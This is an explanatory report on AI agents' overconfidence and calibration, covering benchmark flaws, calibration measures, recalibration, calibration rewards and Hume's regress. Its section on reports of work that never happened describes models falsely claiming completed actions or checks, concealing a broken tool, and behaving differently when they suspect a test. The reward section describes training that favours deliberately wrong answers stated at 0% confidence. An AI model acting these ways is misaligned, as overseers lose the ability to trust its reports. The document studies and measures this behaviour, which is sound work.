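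SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If the flaws are confined to those 82 tasks, a model's true success rate could be at most 16 percentage points higher than the recorded one. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks for its audit, so the share of flawed tasks among the rest is probably lower, but unlikely to be zero.

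These flaws may explain some of the overconfidence at any one moment, but they cannot explain why the Sonnet models' estimates rose during the work, because the tasks and tests stayed the same.

Confidence rose here but fell in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. The Sonnet models rated their own work as they did it, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record. An agent that has just chosen an action may judge it more favorably than an outside reader does. The models and tasks also differed, so testing this explanation would take a direct comparison.

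### Can the agent beat a step counter?

An agent that updates its estimate during the work should at least do better than a program that bases its estimate only on the number of steps taken. Lin and colleagues made this comparison and proposed a calibration measure for the estimates an agent gives as it works.

The measure, called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), pairs every estimate an agent gives during an attempt with that attempt's final outcome. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE.

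A good score can hide large errors. Suppose the agent makes 100 database moves, of which 70 succeed. In each move, it states a 60% chance of success at step 10, and again at step 30 if it is still working. Fifty moves finish successfully before step 30, so only 20 of the other 50 succeed.

| | Estimates | Later successes | Success rate | Estimate minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 100 | 70 | 70% | −10 points |
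| Step 30 | 50 | 20 | 40% | +20 points |
| Together | 150 | 90 | 60% | 0 |

The TC-ECE is zero, although the agent was too pessimistic early on and much too optimistic later. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how far the estimates were too high or too low at each stage.

The tests covered four combinations of model and task. In the first two, agents answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with up to six steps per question. In the other two, agents completed household tasks in a simulated home, with up to 50 steps per task. The step counter was a simple formula, fitted to other attempts, that estimated the chance of success from the number of steps taken so far.

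| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | Which separated successes from failures better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 points | +29 points | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 points | +61 points | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 points | +42 points | Step counter |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 points | +83 points | Step counter |

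All four models became more overconfident towards the end, when a company would most need a warning, though the late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rests on only 13 estimates. Gemini was the strongest of the four and the only one whose stated confidence separated successes from failures clearly better than the step counter did, but its probabilities were far less accurate than the counter's.

In the household tasks, the step count predicted the outcome better than the agents' stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 versus 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 versus 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Successful attempts tended to finish early, while failing ones used up their 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest kind of task, taking 16 steps on average, and 13.5% of the time on the hardest, taking 46. An attempt still running at step 45 would therefore probably fail, but the agents did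 not lower their estimates to match.

The 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B is well below what guessing would score, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor using this signal would do worse than one that ignored it. Pooling all the steps may explain part of the low score, because an agent that grows more confident over time gives its highest estimates at late steps, most of which belong to failing attempts. A company that can already count steps needs to know whether adding the agent's estimate would improve its predictions, and comparing the estimate with the step count doesn't show this.

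The household experiment also shows how early the agents first went wrong. The simulator includes a planner that finds the shortest way to finish from any position, so Lin and colleagues could identify the first action that took an agent further from its goal. In attempts that included such an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' average confidence in that action was 86% and 84%, respectively.

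In about six out of ten of these attempts, the agent later got back to a position as good as the one before the error. Only 10% of them ended in success for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. Another possible reason is that errors are more common on hard tasks, which an agent would often fail anyway. When an agent moves a database without a tight limit on steps, recovering from an error might lead to success more often.

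Each agent also stated its confidence in individual actions. For both models, this confidence was too low on average at the same late steps where the estimate for the whole task was far too high. The company therefore cannot use one of these numbers to judge how far to trust the other.

### People and chatbots looking back

People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn something from doing a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which the psychologist Trent Cash and three colleagues compared people with four chatbots. Both groups answered trivia questions, predicted football results and Academy Award winners, and guessed what hand-drawn sketches showed. They estimated their scores before and afterwards.

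People and chatbots both predicted that they would do better than they did. According to Cash, people who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate afterwards that they had got about 16. The chatbots did not lower their estimates like this, and if anything tended to become more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

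Barkan and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that language models predicted their own accuracy beforehand about as well as people did, or better. The difference was in the estimates made afterwards. A person who cannot identify a sketch will probably remember the difficulty, but the chatbots' later estimates showed little sign of anything similar.

Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years and used updated versions of the chatbots as they came out, but all of those versions are older than the models in the programming experiments. Some newer models behave differently. For example, Claude Opus 5 usually underrated the programs it recreated.

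### Reports of work that never happened

The company usually gets a written report from the agent before it sees any probability. If the agent falsely reports that it compared every table, an estimate based on that report will be wrong however well the reviewer reasons. A false report is a different fault from overconfidence, since an agent can misjudge its chances while accurately describing everything it did.

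OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares how often models' final messages on coding tasks were misleading, for example by claiming completed actions, checks or continuing background work that did not exist. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages were misleading four times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. In a second test, the task called for a web search but the search tool did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention this.

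The smaller models released later in September 2026 also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about coding work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

These ratios show a large improvement on OpenAI's own tests, but a company cannot estimate from them how often Astra will misreport a database move, because a fourfold drop could be from 20% to 5% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran them without the standard instructions that discourage such reports in its products, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

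OpenAI also reran 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models, using simulated tools, and had a monitoring program look for misbehaviour. The program flagged minor problems in 13.6% of the tasks with Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover much more than false reports, but OpenAI's examples of minor problems include overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. Flags for deception and hidden uncertainty were among the types that were rarer with Astra.

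Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may behave a little better in such simulations than in real work. The company can rely less on the agent's honesty if a separate program saves the output of every command, because an engineer can then see whether the comparison of the tables ever ran.

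## Why are systems overconfident, and can training or correction fix it?

Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence in language models. Tests reward guessing, training often ignores the confidence a model states, tools can supply misleading evidence, and a model checks its work with the same knowledge it used to produce it. The cause affects which remedy could work. A correction based on past results can lower confidence estimates that are simply too high, but lowering every estimate will not help an agent recognise its own mistakes.

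### A guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to guess. If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, the model scores p points on average by answering and zero by saying "I don't know", so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

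Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others right. It scores about 64 if it guesses and 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it cannot fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

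They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The model that guesses would now score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the one that admits its ignorance would still score 60. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in May 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

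The argument explains why models guess, but it does not fully explain why they state high confidence. A model could guess and say its answer has a 10% chance of being right, and most tests would score it the same as if it had said 90%. Such tests give models no incentive either to exaggerate their confidence or to state it accurately. They also don't make overconfidence inevitable, since Claude Opus 5 usually underrated the programs it recreated.

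### Training that ignores the number

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection. This stage, called pretraining, uses the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks. This usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward.

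Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to options A to D matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the later training caused some of the miscalibration. However, the comparison covers only one older model and uses token probabilities, which can differ from the confidence a model states in words.

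Later training on human preferences may directly favour a confident tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found that instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, made two coding models more confident in programs that failed. The study measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its own program. OpenCoder's average confidence in failing programs rose from 87% to 92%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates working programs from failing ones, stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing (0.52 before tuning and 0.51 after). DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

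When reinforcement learning rewards only success, an agent that fails after stating 95% confidence gets the same reward as one that fails after stating 5%. Hathidara trained an agent on simulated household tasks with rewards for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but none for accurate confidence. The training left the agent's overconfidence almost unchanged, with an ECE of 0.42 before and 0.43 after. But the training was short and did not raise the agent's success rate, so this result is weak evidence about the much longer training that commercial models receive.

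### Search raises confidence and running code lowers it

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search, which returns text that may be irrelevant or wrong, with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns the result. It tested three versions of a model with 3 billion parameters: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained with reinforcement learning to use it. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

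| Questions and tool | No tool | Instructions to use the tool | Training to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge), search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles), search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths), code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths), code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

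Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Reinforcement learning on tool use strengthened both effects, so it does not always raise confidence. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always finds something that seems to support an answer, whereas a program can crash or return a result that contradicts the model's answer.

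The experiment does not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the question type, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths. The explanation would be more convincing if the model could have used both tools on the same questions. Even the trained model with a code interpreter was at least 87% confident in its wrong answers.

An agent moving a database uses both kinds of tool. It might read in an online guide that the billing software works with version 15 of the database and become more confident, even though the guide describes a different edition. If it instead runs a test bill on the new server, a failure will be hard to overlook.

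### Judging the work with the knowledge that produced it

If an agent fails because it misunderstood the task, it will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the result. In an example from Rathnasuriya and Yang, OpenCoder had to write a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. The prompt told it to answer only if more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", for which there was no penalty. OpenCoder wrote a program that checks whether a number is the *sum* of two squares, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would find nothing wrong with it.

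The example also shows that stating a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, may not be enough to make a model hold back. Rathnasuriya and Yang saw the same behaviour in the other models they tested, but they give no rates.

Their larger experiments fit this explanation, in which a model can assign high probability to every token of a program based on a wrong idea. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote programs for three benchmarks. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short tasks, average confidence was only about one percentage point higher for programs that passed than for programs that failed. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that make more use of existing software libraries, two of the models had higher average confidence for programs that failed. CodeLlama's average was 95.6% for failing programs and 94.3% for passing ones.

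However, shared knowledge cannot be the whole cause. When Kaddour and colleagues told model reviewers to look for bugs, the reviewers found at least one real fault that the same model had missed in an ordinary review, even though it already had the knowledge needed to find it.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Whatever the cause, the company can leave the agent as it is and correct its estimates using past results. This is called recalibration. One common method, Platt scaling, works with the log-odds of a probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits two numbers, a and b, so that

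corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

In the 100 test moves, the agent succeeded 60% of the time when it stated 90%, and 30% of the time when it stated 50%. The corrected log-odds are a + b × the stated log-odds. A stated 50% has log-odds of 0, so a is the log-odds of 30%, which is −0.85. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and should become 60%, which has log-odds of 0.41, so b = (0.41 + 0.85)/2.20 = 0.57. The company can now use a and b to correct any estimate. For example, a stated 70% becomes 41%, and a stated 99% becomes 85%.

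Earlier, the company decided to attempt a move only if the chance of success was above 83%. With this correction, the agent would have to state nearly 99% to reach that threshold. The company should be cautious about that figure, because it has no results for estimates above 90% and is using the formula to extrapolate from lower ones.

Isotonic regression assumes only that if one stated confidence is higher than another, its corrected value should not be lower. Suppose a different agent makes 25 moves at each of four confidence estimates.

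| Stated chance | Successes out of 25 | Observed success rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 32% | 32% |
| 70% | 13 | 52% | 46% |
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 46% |
| 90% | 17 | 68% | 68% |

The agent did worse at 80% than at 70%, which breaks the assumed order, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined rate, 23 out of 50. The method is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data, since a few lucky moves can change a group's rate.

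Neither method helps the company much in predicting which moves will fail. Platt scaling with a positive b keeps the estimates in the same order, so the first agent's AUROC stays at 0.64. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties. In this example, AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.64, but only on the moves used to fit the correction.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured how much recalibration achieves in practice. They split each model's programs into five parts, fitted corrections on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested every part. These are the Brier scores for CodeLlama, using its average token confidence. MBPP+ is a set of 378 introductory programming tasks.

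| Benchmark | Share of programs that passed | Before correction | After Platt scaling | Constant equal to the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 46% | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The corrections removed most of the error, but the corrected estimates were at best slightly better than a constant estimate. Across all four models, four confidence measures and both correction methods, the best result on these two benchmarks was a Brier score 4.1% below the constant's. Recalibration had, in effect, only adjusted the estimates to match the overall pass rate.

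### When the tasks change

A correction also assumes that a given estimate will continue to correspond to the same success rate. If the company fits its correction on small databases and then gives the agent large ones, a stated 90% may no longer mean a 60% chance of success.

A correction that works almost perfectly on one benchmark could leave a model very overconfident on another, as figures from Rathnasuriya and Yang show. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's average confidence was about 92%, and 46% of its programs passed. A Platt correction fitted on MBPP+ would turn 92% confidence into roughly 46%, and higher confidence into higher estimates. On BigCodeBench, the model's average confidence was about 96%, so its corrected estimates would average more than 46%. Only 6.5% of its programs passed, so it would still be about 40 points overconfident.

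A change of task can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to which of its answers are right. On MBPP+, 66% of the programs in CodeLlama's most confident tenth passed, compared with 46% of all its programs. On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident tenth passed, so accepting only those programs would have been worse than choosing at random.

The company therefore needs to check its correction whenever the work changes. It should also check when the developer updates the model, because instruction tuning changed the level of confidence and, for DeepSeek-Coder, how confidence related to success.

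### Calibrators that read the whole run

A correction could do more if it used more than a single number. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Mammen and colleagues later compared with their probes. After an agent finishes, a program computes 48 features from the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. These features describe how confidence changed from step to step, how much it varied within a step, the first and last steps, and properties of the whole run, such as the number of steps.

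A simple formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The developers kept it simple because finished runs with known outcomes are hard to collect. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks that learned directly from the token probabilities.

The next table compares a version that keeps only the most useful features with the agent's stated confidence and with the temperature-scaled average token probability in the last step. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant to make estimates less extreme. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

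| Questions | Stated confidence | Last step, temperature scaling | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.12 / 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.07 / 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.61 | 0.10 / 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.64 |

On GPQA, temperature scaling cut the last step's ECE from 0.42 to 0.14. Its AUROC stayed at 0.61, as expected, because temperature scaling doesn't change how answers are ranked by confidence. Using the whole run instead of only the last step raised AUROC to 0.71, so the earlier steps contained information about which answers were wrong.

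The result for Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than its ECE of 0.03 suggests. The method's Brier score was 0.09, the same as a constant estimate of 10% would get if one answer in ten were right. Its AUROC was only 0.64, so it may have learned little more than that the agents rarely succeeded. Some of its advantage on the other questions may come from the number of steps, which can predict success fairly well by itself.

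Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on several sets of tasks and tested it on GAIA, an unseen benchmark of assistant tasks. It had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, so a correction trained on varied tasks may work better on new tasks than one trained on a single kind. The company could use such a calibrator to decide which finished moves to check, if its supplier gives access to token probabilities.

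### Rewarding an honest number

Developers can also train the model itself to state better probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and the training program computes

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

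p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That average is then p², which grows with p, so finding better answers also raises the reward. The rule still rewards guessing, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.01 on average if the model states that chance as 10%.

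The logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities, but combining it with a reward for correct answers in this way can favour deliberately wrong answers. An honest model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Failing on purpose scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

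Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task where the model had to predict the next of several options. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to choose an invalid option nearly every time with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect ECE and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Its Brier score was 0.22, barely better than the 0.23 it would have scored by always stating 34.4% confidence, so on this task its confidence was calibrated but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

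Xuan and colleagues point out that the Brier reward gives zero to both right and wrong answers stated with 0% confidence, which may make training unstable. Their alternative gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. It weights the confidence part of the reward separately for right and wrong answers, and a short calculation shows that a model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success only if the two weights are equal. If the weight for right answers were twice as large, a model with a 50% chance of success would do best to state 67%.

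Training search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters on this reward reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, while accuracy stayed competitive. The improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. That is encouraging for a company whose agent will search unfamiliar sources, although the tasks were still short-answer questions.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

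Hathidara scored the agent's confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole attempt, because nobody can say for certain whether a single step in a long procedure was right. If the agent states a probability c at some step and the attempt ends with outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the agent earns 1 − (c − Y)² for that step. As before, the agent gets the highest score on average by stating its true chance of finishing successfully, given what has happened so far.

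The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and worked in the simulated household. In each of 120 training rounds, it attempted four tasks six times each. The training program compared the attempts at each task and adjusted the model towards those that succeeded and those in which its confidence was more accurate. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which differed in how they weighted successes and failures and in how they kept the estimates spread out. The control agent was trained without a reward for accurate confidence.

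| Measure | Before training | Control | Four versions with the confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| AUROC within tasks, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

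Much of the large fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant estimate of 5.7% at every step would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the weakest trained version.

After training, the agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail. Before training, with its randomness switched off, its confidence was exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. Afterwards, its first-step confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, before it had seen the result of any action. Its success rate stayed at about 20%.

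The agent did not clearly improve at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. None of the four versions met the criterion Hathidara had set for this in advance. One likely reason is that all six attempts at a task often end the same way, so the training program has no contrast between them to learn from and moves the agent's confidence for that task towards the shared outcome. In a text adventure, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Tasks with more mixed outcomes might therefore teach an agent more about individual attempts.

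Part of the trained confidence also reflects length. In the experiment on recorded attempts, a formula based only on step number and amount of text often did better than the trained confidence. Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that this formula could explain. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.63 in the household, 0.68 in the text adventure and 0.81 in the web shop, compared with close to 0.5 in all three before training. The agent had therefore learned something beyond length, but only a modest amount in the household and the text adventure.

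A company could ask such an agent which databases to leave to an engineer, but the company would still need another way to notice that a move in progress was going wrong.

### What does a model learn when it learns to predict its accuracy?

A model whose confidence estimates improve with training may have learned to recognise what it knows, or only how well it usually does on certain topics. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to find out which by training ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

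Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the models wrote their estimates in words before training but gave them through a probe afterwards.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with two properties of each model's answers. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency describes how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

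consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answers)/ln(number of options).

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 94% and each of the others 2%. Its consistency is 0.79. Its accuracy is 94% if the favoured option is right and 2% if another option is. A prediction based only on consistency would be the same in both cases.

On medical questions about new topics, one model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance of a random guess being right, although it reliably chose a wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

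The reason seems to be how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic test was similar to the training problems, whereas medical topics differ much more from one another. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions went back to following consistency on science and medical questions. Across all tests, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to the training data. Predictions also began to follow consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

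A model can always detect how strongly it favours an answer, whatever the topic. Yax and colleagues compare this skill to looking inward. They compare a second skill, estimating how often the answers it strongly favours are wrong, to knowing someone's record. A model can learn this second skill only from examples, and examples from one topic help little with others.

This matters most for errors that a model makes confidently. Such errors can sometimes be detected, since Tan and colleagues trained probes that picked out many errors that a model repeated every time. But results from Yax and colleagues suggest that training helps mainly with confident errors that resemble those in the training data. On unfamiliar work, a model is likely to give a firmly held false belief the same high confidence as a true one. The experiments covered only small models that answered without reasoning, and a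 larger agent that can test its beliefs may do better.

If the company's agent has often confused two database versions, training on those failures could teach it to lower its estimated chance of success when the version matters. The same training would probably not help the first time the agent is sure that the wrong server is the live one. To catch that mistake, the company needs a check that does not depend on the agent's belief, such as seeing which server is still receiving new orders.

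## Can a reasoner measure the fallibility of its own reasoning?

When an agent reviews its own work, it uses the same reasoning that may have gone wrong. If it then estimates how reliable its reviews are, it uses that reasoning again. People have the same problem. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that anyone who kept checking their judgement like this would end up with no confidence in anything.

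### Hume's regress

The argument has four steps.

1. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them. A reasoner must therefore weigh each conclusion against a history of the times their reasoning was right and the times it was wrong. Even a proof then gives only a probability.
2. Judgements that are merely probable need the same correction. The most sensible and experienced person remembers past errors and must expect more of them.
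3. The correction is also a judgement by a fallible mind. The reasoner may have misjudged their own reliability, so the correction needs correcting, and so on without end.
4. Each correction takes away some of the original confidence, and nothing finite can survive endless reduction.

Hume supports the first step with an argument about sums. Nobody is completely certain of a long addition, which consists of many additions of two small numbers. If each of those were certain, the total would be certain too, so even the simplest addition must be slightly uncertain. In modern terms, someone who gets each small addition right 99.99% of the time will get 1,000 of them in a row right only about 90% of the time.

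Hume wrote that he could find no error in the argument, but he did not think anyone could believe its conclusion. People form judgements as involuntarily as they breathe, and after one or two rounds of self-examination the mind is under such strain that further doubts lose their force. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. He also rejected the reply that an argument against reason defeats itself by relying on reason. In his view, the argument and the authority of reason would weaken together until both were gone.

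Most later philosophers were unimpressed by the argument. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", and Thomas Reid criticised it but agreed that reason cannot be used to defend reason.

### Doubts that cancel out

The fourth step has a mathematical gap, because an endless series of reductions can leave confidence well above zero if each is smaller than the last. If a confidence of 90% loses 1% of its value, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, it never falls below 89%.

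The fourth step also has a more serious problem. Hume assumes that each new doubt must lower confidence, but a reasoner can misjudge their reliability in either direction. Suppose a woman's record leaves open whether she is right 90% or 99% of the time, and she considers the two equally likely. Her confidence in her next answer should be

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.945.

Now she doubts that the two figures are equally likely. The lower one may have a 60% chance of being right, which would give 0.936, or a 40% chance, which would give 0.954. If she has no reason to favour either, the average is again 0.945. She can add as many levels of doubt as she likes, and the estimate will stay the same as long as each doubt gives her no more reason to lower it than to raise it.

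One-sided doubt, by contrast, should lower her confidence. If there is a 10% chance that she has misread her record completely and her answers are no better than coin tosses, her confidence should drop to 0.9 × 0.945 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90. Hume's regress needs a new doubt like this at every level, but he gives no reason why the doubts should all be one-sided. Ten of them would bring her down to 66%, and an endless series would bring her to 50%, which is complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question. Her confidence could not fall to zero, because confidence in an answer and confidence in its opposite add up to 100% and the argument applies equally to both.

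*Rational Reflection* (Christensen, 2010) illustrates the difference with two people who both give a 70% chance that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that 70% is exactly what her evidence supports, but she has no reason to think it too high rather than too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden, a Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of things he would dislike, so he should lower his estimate.

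Even this rule has exceptions. In another of Christensen's examples, adapted from Timothy Williamson, Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from minute to minute. She is 30% confident that it points to minute 21, 20% confident in each of the minutes next to it, and 10% in each of the next two. She then learns that 30% is the right confidence in minute 21 if the hand is there, and that a lower figure is right if it is anywhere else. So she is 70% sure that her 30% is too high, and certain that it is not too low. If she switched to the average of the figures that might be right, her confidence would fall to about 19%, although 30% was the correct response to what she saw. Christensen considers several ways to resolve this puzzle, which arises because learning that her confidence was exactly right would also tell Chloe where the hand is.

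Doubt about reliability that cancels out for one answer can still matter for a long procedure. If the woman with the uncertain record has to give 30 right answers in a row, using 94.5% for each answer gives her an 18% chance of success. Averaging her chances of success under the two possible reliabilities gives 39%, because if she is right 99% of the time, she will probably answer all 30 correctly.

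So the regress does not have to destroy confidence. But the calculation took the 90% and the 99% as given, and in practice she has to estimate them somehow. Suppose she made ten mistakes in her last 100 answers, eight of them because of a false rule that she still believes. If she marks the answers herself, she will find two mistakes and conclude that she is right 98% of the time. Reflecting further on that 98% will not uncover the other eight. To find them, she needs to compare her answers with outcomes or have them checked by someone who does not share her false rule.

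### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the victim feels fine. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her conclusion, even if the altitude has not affected her and her calculation was flawless.

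In Christensen's version, the pilot is considering an airstrip 50 miles farther away when he sees that his altimeter reads 10,825 feet. Pilots often hear that they should start to worry at about 10,000 feet. Christensen argues that relying on the fuel calculation would be grossly irrational, even if the altimeter is broken and the plane is much lower.

Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question, from higher-order evidence, which bears only on whether someone has reasoned well about it. When a pilot works out how much fuel is in the tank, the fuel gauge provides first-order evidence and the altimeter reading is higher-order evidence.

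Hypoxia might make a pilot too cautious or too confident, but Christensen argues that these doubts don't cancel out for someone who is already extremely confident, because he could have been far too confident but hardly much too cautious. Suppose the pilot was 99% confident in a calculation, now thinks there is an even chance that he is hypoxic, and knows that hypoxic pilots get such calculations right half the time. His confidence should fall to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 75%. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) gives a general equation for revising a belief when the evidence about one's own reliability is itself uncertain, and applies it to hypoxia.

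The same problem arises even when the evidence proves the answer. In Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), someone reads that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. She then learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong without noticing. The two statements still prove her answer, but given those figures she should be only about 20% confident in it. A friend who has the same information but drank no coffee can remain certain. Christensen says that the person who drank it must "bracket" her reasons, or set them aside even though they are good.

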